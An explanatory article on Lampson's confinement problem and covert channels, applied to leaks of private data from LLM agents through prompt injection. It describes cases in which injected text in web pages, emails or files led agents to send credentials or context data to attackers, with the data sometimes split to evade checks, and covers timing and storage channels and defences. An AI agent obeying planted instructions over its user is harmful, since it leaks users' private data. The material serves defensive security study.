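# The Confinement Problem and Covert Channels in LLM Agents

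## LLM agents, injected instructions and leaked data

An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly calls software functions, known as tools, and reads what they return until it has finished a task. Tools might read mail, fetch web pages, run code or open tickets in a company's issue tracker. Agents are useful largely because people give them access to private material, but most agents also read text that strangers wrote. If a stranger's text can steer the agent, and the stranger can observe something the agent does, the stranger may obtain private data. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

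Operating-system security has long dealt with programs that people trust with data but that may serve someone else's interests. Butler Lampson named this the confinement problem in a 1973 note. Confining a program means running it so that it cannot pass its input data to anyone but its caller. Blocking the obvious outputs is not enough, because a program can also leak data through effects that nobody designed for communication, such as whether a file exists or how long a job takes. Such a leak is a covert channel if it breaks the system's security policy.

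The confinement problem concerns leaks from deployed LLM systems, which *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats separately from leaks of training data. A deployed system can leak whatever the user has shared with it, either through its actions or through side effects that an outsider can measure. Training data can leak because models memorise some of it, and attackers can sometimes extract it.

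### The agent loop

A language model on its own only continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for each possible next token. Surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, turns this into something that acts. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way:

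1. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

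A model's context is the text it processes at a given step, and its context window is the most text it can process at once. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever a tool returned at the third step is still in the context at the fortieth. Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far, but something the model read early on may well still influence it after that.

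An agent's final answer is only one of its outputs, since every tool call can also change or send something. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that used a small open model to summarise a web page. Hidden instructions in the page led the agent to send private data from its context to an attacker-controlled server, while the user still got a harmless-looking summary. Checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

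### Why planted text can work as an instruction

The hidden instructions in that experiment are an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in data the agent reads and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. David C gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

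The user may never see the planted text. Lan and colleagues put theirs in places such as a page's title and description, which many assistants load automatically to build a link preview. Attackers can also get users to enter the text themselves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One step in the prompt was to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs.

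Database software once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the values to the database separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. David C argues that no such fix can be applied to language models. A model predicts the next token from a single sequence containing all of its input.

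Developers use role labels as a substitute. The harness marks each stretch of the prompt as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give instructions from some roles more weight than others. The model is supposed to treat tool output, which includes web pages and emails, as information and not as instructions. But nothing outside the model enforces the labels, and the model follows them only as a statistical tendency learned in training.

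Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly role labels affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probes could only pick up the effect of the label itself. The researchers then relabelled real user messages from chat logs as tool output and ran the probes on them. The probes still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output, so the wording affected the model's representation far more than the label did.

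The probes' ratings also predicted whether an agent would follow an injected command. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file while it summarised a web page, using the same command each time but changing the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probes rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where they rated it most like user text. The researchers probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

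It would be good to know whether better training could make the separation perfect. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argue that it can't while trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations. Part of their argument is a standard result from statistics. Suppose a test looks at one internal representation and has to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally common. The lowest error rate any test can reach is

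error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. At TV = 0.98 the best possible test still gets one case in a hundred wrong.

The formula is sound, but the conclusion depends on TV being below 1. For single words that is obvious, because the word "send" starts as the same vector whoever wrote it. But the model's decisions depend on later representations, which also reflect position, labels and surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that TV is below 1 for those. The probe results suggest the assumption is realistic for the models Ye and colleagues examined. The theorem also does not cover systems in which software outside the model decides which tool calls may run, and it does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed.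 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is more cautious. It describes most current methods of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics and leaves open whether full separation is possible.

Measured attack success rates are now low for the best models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. That figure comes from Anthropic's own documentation.

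These rates should be read with care because an attacker can usually try again. The security writer Bruce Schneier compares models on a benchmark from the testing firm Gray Swan (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). One attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at 3.1% would give about 38%, so presumably some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For Opus 5, the fifteen-attempt rate was 2.0%. In newer Gray Swan results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, rates range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

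Schneier thinks that prevention is impossible in the general case but that blocking specific cases is getting much better. Anthropic likewise expects that defences inside the model will never be fully effective. An assistant that handles thousands of outside messages gives attackers thousands of chances, so its operator should plan for a successful injection even if the success rate is low. The damage then depends on how much data the agent can leak.

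### The mailbox assistant

Suppose an assistant has the three tools below. The mailbox contains a 128-bit cryptographic key sent by a colleague and one email from an attacker. One of the allowed sites has 1,000 pages, and the attacker can see its access log, perhaps because they help run it.

| Tool | What the agent can do with it | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read every message, including the one with the key and the one from the attacker | Nothing |
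| Page fetcher | Request pages from a fixed list of allowed sites | For one site, which of its 1,000 pages the agent requested, and when |
| Ticket tracker | Create tickets | Every ticket, because outsiders can read the tracker |

Suppose the user asks for a summary of all the mail about a project. The model requests a mailbox search, and the harness appends the matching messages to the context. If those messages include both the key and the attacker's email, the context holds them in one sequence with the user's request, and any of the three can affect the next tool call. The attacker still can't read the mailbox, the context or the summary, and can see only the tracker and one site's log.

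In security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into using that authority on their behalf. Lan and colleagues apply the idea to agents, as does David C. He adds that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit the damage instead.

The simplest way to leak the key would be to write it in a ticket, and a filter that searches outgoing tickets for the key would stop that. The page fetcher can reach only approved sites, but a case that Anthropic describes shows that approval alone is weak protection. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran behind a filter that allowed traffic only to listed addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other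 files through that API to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the API's address was on the list. Anthropic now regards each entry on such a list as granting access to every function at that address. The attacker in the mailbox example has only a log of which pages the agent fetched and when.

### Bits and entropy

Whether that log is enough depends on how much information the attacker needs. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of a secret is the average number of bits that someone would have to learn to become certain of it, given what they already know. If the secret can take several values with probabilities p, its entropy is

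H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all the possible values. When all N values are equally likely this comes to log₂ N, the number of times one can halve the list of candidates before a single one remains.

A randomly chosen 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) equally likely values, so its entropy is 128 bits, however it is written down. As text, the key might take up 32 characters and 256 bits of storage, but an attacker who knows the format still has only 128 bits to learn. Each bit the attacker learns halves the number of keys left to try.

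Now suppose the mailbox also holds a medical test result, positive or negative. If the attacker considers both equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If the attacker knows that only 1% of people who take the test get a positive result, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, because guessing "negative" would nearly always be right. But that figure is an average over all patients. For the 1% who test positive, leaking a single yes or no is enough to tell the attacker the opposite of what they would have assumed.

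## Lampson's confinement problem and its agent version

The shared computers of the early 1970s ran many people's programs at once, and users could call programs that others had written. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes three parties to such a call. A customer gives some private data to a service, a program that may well be proprietary, and the service's owner must not learn the data.

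Lampson assumed that the operating system already prevented the service from accessing anything the customer had not given it. The service could still harm the customer in two ways. It could do the job badly, but the customer would then have the wrong output as evidence and could claim compensation. It could also leak the data to the service's owner, and the customer would generally have no sign of the leak.

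Lampson wanted a way to confine an arbitrary program, so that the customer would not have to know whether a service was honest. A program that works when it runs freely might fail under confinement, and the system might trap a program that tried to escape, but no confined program should be able to leak data.

### The seven leaks

Lampson listed seven leaks, numbered from 0, and credited the last two to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

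| Leak | What the service does | How the owner gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the data in its own memory after the call ends | Calls the service later and collects the data |
| 1 | Writes to a permanent file in the owner's directory | Reads the file at leisure |
| 2 | Creates a temporary file and gives the owner access to it | Checks at intervals whether the file exists |
| 3 | Sends a message through the system's own message facility | Receives it in a program the owner controls |
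| 4 | Encodes the data in the bill | Receives a copy of the bill |
| 5 | Opens and closes a file that the owner can write to | Tries to open the same file and sees whether that works |
| 6 | Varies how heavily it uses the machine | Watches how the machine performs |

The leak through the bill is hard to close because the owner is entitled to see the bill. If a bill can be any whole number of cents from $0.00 to $9.99, there are 1,000 possible amounts, so one bill can carry almost 10 bits and 13 bills can carry a 128-bit key. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that cutting it to zero would take much more. If the owner also pays for the computing that the service uses, the service can encode data in the amount of time it takes, but this second leak disappears if the customer pays instead.

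The file lock matters for a different reason, which is that the service writes nothing. Many systems prevent a program from opening a file for writing while another program is reading it. Suppose the service can read a file that the owner can write to. The owner's attempt to open the file for writing fails if the service has it open and succeeds if not, so the owner learns one bit either way. The two programs have to stay in step to send a longer message, and Lampson used three files for this. One file's lock holds the current bit, and the locks on the other two signal that a bit is ready and that the owner has received it. A system that only checks permissions would allow this, because the service only reads files it is allowed to read.

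A technical bulletin for Multics, a time-sharing operating system of the period, calls the file lock a classic covert channel and describes another that uses a full disk. Any program can find out whether the disk is full by asking for more space, so a program with access to secrets can send one bit at a time by filling the disk or leaving room.

For leak 6, the service varies its mix of computing and disk use, or how often it makes the system fetch pages of memory, and another program running at the same time detects the change in performance. Other users' activity adds noise, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding gets the data through reliably if the service has any effect at all, though the data rate may be very low. Someone later demonstrated such a channel on Multics using page fetches, according to an account on Multicians, a site about the system's history. The writer concluded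 that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel, since whether one program has to wait can depend on what another does.

### Lampson's rules

Lampson began with the rule that a confined program must not be able to keep information within itself from one call to the next. He thought this was easy to enforce on most systems. In the programming language ALGOL, for example, a procedure meets this rule if it has no persistent variables of its own and uses no global ones.

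Given that, one further rule, which Lampson called total isolation, is enough to guarantee confinement: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He found this rule "quite impractical" because a call here is any transfer of control that the confined program causes. The file lock shows that an innocent-looking request to the supervisor (the core of the operating system, which controls the other programs) can leak, so the rule has to forbid such requests. But a program also causes the supervisor to act without making a request, for example when it reads input or when its turn on the processor ends, and leak 6 uses those effects. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Confinement Problem* that a totally isolated program could therefore produce no output and use no processor, storage or network.

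The transitivity rule is looser. If a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the system must confine that program too. Trusting a program here means believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it. The customer has to trust the supervisor because the supervisor can't be confined.

To deserve this trust, a supervisor has to block every channel. Lampson sorted the channels into storage that the supervisor maintains, legitimate outputs such as the bill, and covert channels. By covert channels he meant only effects never intended to carry information, such as system load. He thought storage was fairly easy to handle once someone had identified all of it. For the file lock, the supervisor can give the confined program a private copy of the file as soon as anyone else tries to write to the original, so the writer never finds out that the program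 was reading it.

Two more rules deal with the bill and the system load:

- Masking: a confined program must let its caller determine everything it puts into legitimate and covert channels.
- Enforcement: the supervisor must make sure that what the program puts into covert channels matches what the caller specified.

Lampson compared letting customers determine their own bills to using a purchase order. The vendor publishes a price formula, the customer works out the bill from it, and the service can refuse the job. The service presumably has to decide before seeing the data, because a later refusal could leak a bit. The supervisor might enforce the caller's specification on system load by slowing the program down or making unneeded disk requests. Lampson considered this "conceptually straightforward" but thought the overhead might be high. As a lower-overhead alternative for customers who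 can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels.

The weak point here is the list of channels. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He treated his own examples as complete only to make what he called a plausibility argument.

### Lipner's reply

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner examined what a real operating system could enforce. For storage, he proposed a mandatory policy, a set of rules on information flow that the system enforces on every program regardless of what the program or its user chooses. Military systems of the time gave files and programs security levels. Under a rule called the *-property (pronounced "star property"), a program can write only to files at its own level or higher, so a borrowed program that handles secret data can't copy that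 data to a file its uncleared author can read.

Lipner thought a second rule, the "high water mark" rule, would also close the channels, but Saltzer's *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) showed that it opens a new one. The rule gives each new file the level of the most secret thing its creator has read. Nobody at a lower level can read the file, but they may be able to tell that it exists. So a confined program can send a 10-bit number n by creating n files, which any unclassified program can count.

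Timing was harder. Lipner proposed giving each program a virtual time that depends only on what the program itself does. A given function would always appear to take the same time, however busy the machine was, so no program could use its clock to detect another's activity. Crowell and colleagues describe two obstacles: programs on nearly every system share resources, and users can sense real time outside the system. A person at a terminal can notice that a result came late, whatever the program's clock shows.

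The other problem was lost performance. One way to stop programs from affecting each other's speed is to reserve processor time for each. If ten programs each have a tenth of the processor, a program running alone still gets only a tenth, and the rest sits idle. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, quotes Lipner's verdict that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel would bring a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lecture notes from Purdue University, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, add that he suspected closing it might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

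Later work has mostly supported Lampson's view. *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (2010) proposes that cloud providers force programs to run deterministically, an approach similar to virtual time. This would make every timing channel inside the cloud useless, but the paper does not settle whether interactive web applications could run that way. *Time Protection* (2018) reports that a formal proof had ruled out storage channels in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but that it was not yet possible to prove that a non-trivial system has no timing channels.

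### Noninterference

Lampson and Lipner had to reason from lists of channels. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a definition, noninterference, that needs no list. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes one part of a system as noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part sees afterwards.

For confinement, let p be the public inputs, s the secret, and view(p, s) everything an outsider can observe when the system runs on them. The system has noninterference if

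view(p, s) = view(p, s′) for every p, s and s′.

If the public inputs stay fixed and only the secret changes, the outsider's view must stay the same. In the mailbox example, the secret is the key, and the public inputs include the user's request and the attacker's email. The view is the tracker and one site's log, including when entries appear. The condition has to hold for every possible p, so it covers every email the attacker could send. It also covers channels nobody has thought of, but only if they show up in the view. If an analyst leaves the timestamps out of the view, the proof will hold, but the timestamps may still leak the key.

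Revealing a violation therefore takes a pair of runs, as *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes when it adapts the idea to security testing. A ticket with an ordinary title looks harmless by itself, so an auditor would have to see that the title changes when the key changes.

Language models complicate the definition because they usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they produce. The same request with the same key can then lead to different tickets on different days, so the two views may differ even if nothing leaks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, therefore state their guarantee for agent programs in terms of probabilities. Leaving aside runs that never finish, every possible view v must be equally likely whatever the secret is:

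P(view = v | p, s) = P(view = v | p, s′).

A stricter alternative is to hold all the random choices, r, fixed and require that view(p, s, r) equal view(p, s′, r) for every r. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses a condition of this type, in which an agent must act the same way in two states of the world if they look the same to it and the random choices are the same. The proof takes one line because an agent's action in that design depends only on what the system shows it and on the random choices, so an agent that never receives the key can't leak it.

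The strict version implies the probabilistic one if the random choices don't depend on the secret, but the probabilistic version doesn't imply the strict one. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin and creates a ticket that records whether the coin matched the first bit of the key. If the coin stays hidden, the attacker sees "match" half the time whatever the key is, and so learns nothing about the key. But the agent fails the strict test, because changing the key's first bit while keeping the coin flip the same changes the ticket.

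Randomness also makes small leaks hard to find by testing. Suppose an agent marks half its tickets as urgent when the key's first bit is 0, and 60% of them when it is 1. Someone who guesses the bit from one ticket will be right 55% of the time, and someone who counts 400 tickets, all from runs with the same key, will be right about 98% of the time. If the difference were one percentage point instead of ten, reaching that accuracy would take roughly 40,000 tickets. A tester looking for the leak has the same difficulty as an attacker using it. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence for tool-using agents, accordingly treats probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison, not as something that a finite number of observed runs could establish.

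Many proofs also ignore whether a run finishes, which can leak about one bit per run. Garby and colleagues consider a single such bit unremarkable, but they found that the bits can add up in CaMeL, a leading defence for agents. CaMeL tracks secret data inside a program and blocks forbidden tool calls, but it does not track the ordinary retry loop that the program runs in. An attacker could therefore rerun the program and extract a whole secret from a series of blocked and unblocked attempts.

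Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. The assistant is doing what the user wants, but it violates noninterference because outsiders see replies that depend on a private calendar. The usual remedy is declassification, the deliberate, authorised release of particular data, but someone has to write a release policy for each task.

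Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys text from outside. A leak counts only if the reference agent does not have it too. An injected instruction that makes the assistant send the calendar is therefore acceptable, since a genuine meeting request would have got the same answer, but one that makes it add a password reset code causes a leak. This comparison requires a plan that is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. The mailbox assistant chooses each tool call as it goes, so it has no reference agent. Noninterference with respect to the key alone is still a sensible goal for the mailbox, because summarising project mail never requires anyone outside to learn the key.

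### The mailbox assistant in Lampson's roles

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, recasts Lampson's roles for systems in which learned agents play both the service and its owner. In the mailbox example the owner is just a person who wrote an email:

| Lampson's setting | The mailbox assistant |
|---|---|
| Customer | The user whose mail it is |
| Service | The model, which chooses the tool calls |
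| Owner | The attacker, who reads the tracker and one site's log |
| Supervisor | The harness and the operating system beneath it |
| Other programs that the service calls | The tools and the sites they contact |
| Bill | Tickets and page requests |

The most obvious difference from Lampson's case is that the attacker did not write the service. Lampson's program carries out its owner's intentions from the start, whereas the assistant begins by working for the user and may start following the attacker's instructions when it reads the email. Anyone who can send mail can take the owner's role, so the user can't solve the problem by choosing a reputable vendor. But Lampson's goal carries over unchanged, because he wanted to confine arbitrary programs, which include programs that strangers can redirect.

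No injection can steer the assistant until it reads untrusted text, so the defender can wait until then to restrict it. Lampson's customer did not have this advantage. Dongol proves that, for agents with a fixed plan, it is enough to withdraw every tool an injection could use no later than the first untrusted read, under conditions that include each injection being a single call. Withdrawing the tools later can give an injection time to use them. In one of his examples, the agent loses its sending tool after it reads an untrusted email but before it reads a new secret, and it can still send out what it remembers from an earlier session.

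That example breaks Lampson's rule against memory, as many real agents do. An assistant might save notes between sessions so that the user doesn't have to repeat things. If it saves the key on Monday, an email that arrives on Thursday could get it to put the key in a ticket, which is a version of leak 0. The rule still works well for agents because the notes sit in files that the harness controls. The harness can start each task with an empty context and no notes, if the user accepts the loss of continuity. If the assistant can read its own tickets, the harness has to treat the tracker as memory too.

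Transitivity is harder to satisfy. The assistant's tools and the websites behind its page fetcher are other people's programs. The user has no reason to trust the site whose log the attacker reads, and the harness can't confine a server that someone else runs. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes agents that increasingly discover their tools while running, so nobody may have decided beforehand whether to trust those tools. The rule is still logically correct, but the assistant can't satisfy it while it has the page fetcher. Total isolation is still sufficient too, but the assistant then couldn't even search the mailbox.

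The user also can't read the program's logic. Lampson's customer often couldn't either, so most of Lampson's rules work from outside the program. Masking is the exception, because the caller must be able to work out in advance what the program should send. Schroeder de Witt imagines a customer who can tell whether a bill is plausible but not whether it is exactly right, and so can't mask it. He argues that learned agents generally put people in this position, because nobody has a complete specification of what the agents should do. A user who could dictate the exact text of each ticket wouldn't need the assistant to write it. Masking can still work for things the user doesn't care about, such as the exact time the harness sends a request.

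Enforcement carries over to agents for anything that passes through the harness, because the harness can delay, reshape or refuse any tool call. It does not control how busy a shared server looks to its other users, so the underlying systems still have to handle leak 6.

That leaves Lampson's less demanding alternative, which carries over best to agents because it does not depend on who wrote the program or how it works. Schroeder de Witt considers it the only guarantee the customer keeps, and the guarantee is that the owner can learn at most the channel's capacity per message times the number of messages. To apply this limit, the mailbox assistant's operator would have to work out how many different tickets and page requests the attacker could tell apart, and how many the assistant can make. Even a very low limit might not protect the one-bit medical test result.

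## Legitimate outputs, storage channels and timing channels

Lampson's limit covers only the channels that the operator has counted. The channels in the mailbox example are of three kinds:

- A legitimate channel is an output that users want from the program but that may carry hidden data. Lampson's bill is one, and so are the assistant's tickets.
- A storage channel is a leak in which one party alters some shared state and another observes it, as with the file lock.
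- A timing channel is a leak in which the information lies in when something happens or how long it takes. Lampson's leak 6, where the service slows the machine down, can work this way.

People also use the term "covert channel" for some of these, but its meaning has changed since 1973.

### How the meaning of "covert" changed

Of Lampson's seven leaks, only the effect on system load is covert by his own narrow definition. He counted all the others except the bill as storage, including the message facility and the file lock.

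Richard Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) calls a channel overt if it uses something that people normally treat as a container for data, such as a file or a buffer. A covert channel uses something else, such as a file lock, a device-busy flag, or the passing of time. Kemmerer acknowledges in a footnote that this differs from Lampson's definition. Kemmerer's definition makes the file lock covert, along with the system load. A service that writes to a file in its owner's directory is using an overt channel, and the ordinary access rules are supposed to stop it.

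The US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers, which date from 1983, define a covert channel as one that a program can use to transfer information in a way that "violates the system's security policy". *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the official guidance on this part of the criteria, gives a more exact definition. It treats the policy as an abstract model that specifies which parties may communicate. Communication between two programs on the real system is covert if and only if the model forbids communication between the parties they represent.

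Under this definition, the same mechanism can be covert on one system and harmless on another. Gligor compares a policy that keeps two programs entirely apart with one that lets information flow from less secret programs to more secret ones. If the less secret program signals to the other by filling the disk, the signal violates the first policy but not the second, which would let the program send the same information in an ordinary message. A signal in the opposite direction violates both.

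The definition also makes it hard to tell a covert channel from a bug. Gligor suggests asking whether a change to the system's specification would remove the channel. No such change can remove channels that exist because programs share a processor or a memory bus, but it can remove some that come from a single design decision. For example, UNIX refuses to delete a non-empty directory. If a secret directory is inside an unclassified one, a program with access to secrets can signal to an unclassified program by adding or removing a file in the secret directory. The unclassified program tries to delete that directory and learns from the result whether it was empty. Multics did not have this channel because it deleted non-empty directories too. Changing UNIX to do the same would be difficult because existing programs may rely on the refusal.

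"Covert channel" now usually means a storage or timing channel that breaks the policy. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* calls this the modern usage and treats Lampson's legitimate channels as a different subject, information hiding. Millen adds that the usage would reflect a better understanding of the problem "if we could figure out the difference between storage and timing channels".

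### Where storage ends and timing begins

Millen first heard of covert channels at a meeting at MITRE, a US research organisation, about an experimental secure operating system. The designer explained that a program with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and a less privileged program could notice. Millen had just proved that the system satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, the standard mathematical statement of military secrecy rules. The proof did not rule out this channel, because access-control models of this type do not represent covert channels.

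The full disk shows that one channel can be both a storage channel and a timing channel. He and Gligor (1992), in *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code*, point out that the receiver can detect the full disk in two ways. A request for space may return an error message, or it may take a different amount of time. The sender does the same thing in both cases.

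Kemmerer listed minimum conditions for storage and timing channels. In both, the sender and receiver need access to the same attribute of a shared resource, and some way to start the exchange and keep in step. For a storage channel, the sender must also be able to change the attribute, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. For a timing channel, both must also have access to a clock, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver takes to detect a change in the attribute.

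He and Gligor showed that the timing conditions were too strict. The sender needs no clock, since it only has to cause a delay. The parties don't need access to the same resource either, because the sender can slow down other programs that are ahead of the receiver in the queue. The receiver's clock can even be outside the computer, a possibility that was also an obstacle to Lipner's virtual time. So hiding the time from an agent does not close its timing channels if the attacker has a clock.

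The standard puzzle case is the disk arm, which moves the reading head across a disk's numbered cylinders. Many systems handle disk requests in the order in which the arm reaches them as it sweeps in one direction. Course slides from UC Davis describe two virtual machines that share a disk, where the policy forbids the high-security machine to send anything to the low-security one:

1. The low machine reads from cylinder 150, which leaves the arm there.
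2. The high machine reads from cylinder 140 or cylinder 160.
3. The low machine asks for cylinders 139 and 161 together.

If the arm has just moved down to 140, the data from 139 arrives first. If it has moved up to 160, the data from 161 arrives first. The order reveals one bit without the low machine reading a clock.

This is a storage channel by the usual definition, with the position of the arm as the stored state. But the low machine could learn the same bit by timing the two requests instead of noting their order. *ECS 235B, Lecture 23* (2019), from the same course, concludes that this version looks like a timing channel. Wray (1992) used cases with aspects of both types to argue that the traditional division does not work, and proposed a model of timing channels that also allows for storage characteristics. Gligor agrees that there is no fundamental difference in theory and keeps the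 two terms only for consistency with the US criteria. A designer can turn a timing channel into a storage channel by giving the two parties shared variables to synchronize them, and can reverse the change by replacing those variables with a clock.

The labels are still useful if they describe a way of using a resource, not the resource itself. Making the low machine's clock less precise would hinder the timing version of the disk-arm channel but would not change the order of arrival. An operator therefore needs to know everything an outsider can observe about a shared resource, which the view in the definition of noninterference is supposed to contain.

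### Why most agent leaks need no covert channel

Many systems use a discretionary policy, in which the owner of a file decides who may read it. A program that runs for a user can normally share the user's files as freely as the user can. A Trojan horse, which is a program with a hidden malicious function, can therefore use ordinary requests to copy a file to a public directory or send it in a message. The system can't distinguish these requests from ones the user intended.

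Gligor concludes that covert channels are irrelevant under a discretionary policy, because such a policy can't stop a program from leaking data openly. They matter under a mandatory policy, which blocks open leaks. Similarly, *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need covert channels to leak secrets, and Gligor excludes administrators from the analysis because they have more effective ways to leak them.

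Covert channels can also carry information inwards, to a trusted program that a policy may forbid untrusted data to reach. Gligor gives the example of an accounts program that prints cheques. A Trojan horse in that program could receive instructions from an untrusted user over a covert channel and print unauthorised cheques. The mailbox attacker doesn't need a covert channel to send instructions, because the assistant reads incoming mail as part of its job.

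Covert channel analysis is still an option in US government practice. Under the control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an organisation identifies possible storage or timing channels and estimates the maximum bandwidth of each. The page shows no baseline that includes the control, even for high-impact systems, so organisations have to choose to add it.

An agent that can send mail to any address or fetch any page is like a program under a discretionary policy. An attacker who gains control of it can make it send the data out. The leaks from Claude Code and Claude Cowork described earlier worked this way. Both used outputs the agent was allowed to produce, so neither needed a storage or timing channel.

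Most reported agent leaks probably use legitimate outputs, but the reports are a biased sample. Researchers who record network requests will find leaks in those requests, while a leak through timing might leave nothing that anyone recognises. Millen recalls that the question of whether anyone had really exploited covert channels went unanswered for many years because the subject was so sensitive. Bob Morris finally answered "Yes" at a workshop and, in Millen's account, said nothing more. The evidence does show that attackers can leak data from many current agents through legitimate outputs alone, so they have little reason to use a slower and less reliable route.

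### The Silent Egress experiment

An experiment by Lan and colleagues at eBay shows how little an attacker needs. They ran it entirely on local machines, with an agent that used Qwen2.5 7B and could make web requests to any address. The agent had private data in its context, and the user always asked it to summarise a page. One server supplied the malicious pages and another recorded every request to the attacker's address, so the researchers did not have to infer a leak from the agent's reply.

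The researchers varied where the planted instruction appeared (the page's title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the data in one request or in four fragments sent separately. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

A request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%). The final reply was nearly always harmless. In 120 other runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, so the planted text caused the requests.

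With direct delivery, where the agent had to send everything at once, the position of the instruction made little difference. The attack succeeded in every run when the instruction was in the title, body or link text, and in 96.7% of runs when it was in the description. Splitting the data made the attack less reliable, with a request getting through in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the combination. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes lost track of the longer instructions.

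Splitting also made each request look less suspicious. The first request visibly contained sensitive data in 96.7% of single-request runs, but in only 26.3% of split runs. These figures need some caution because the paper reports a lower rate, 15.8%, for the first three requests of a split attack than for the first request alone. That is impossible under the paper's own definition, since any run that counts for the first request must also count for the first three. The main results also leave out how often all four fragments arrived, so the success rate for split attacks measures how often the agent contacted the attacker's server, not how often all the data was stolen.

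The researchers then tested defences against the simplest attack, with 30 runs for each. Without any defence, the attack succeeded every time. A system prompt that told the model never to follow instructions from web content cut the success rate to 66.7%. Marking the web content as untrusted made no difference, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that wording affects a model's representation more than labels do. With both defences, the attack succeeded in 56.7% of runs.

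A list of allowed sites stopped every attack, although the agent still tried to send the data in all 30 runs. That result follows almost directly from the setup, because the attacker's address was plainly not on the list. The researchers note that a real attacker might compromise a legitimate site and go through that instead.

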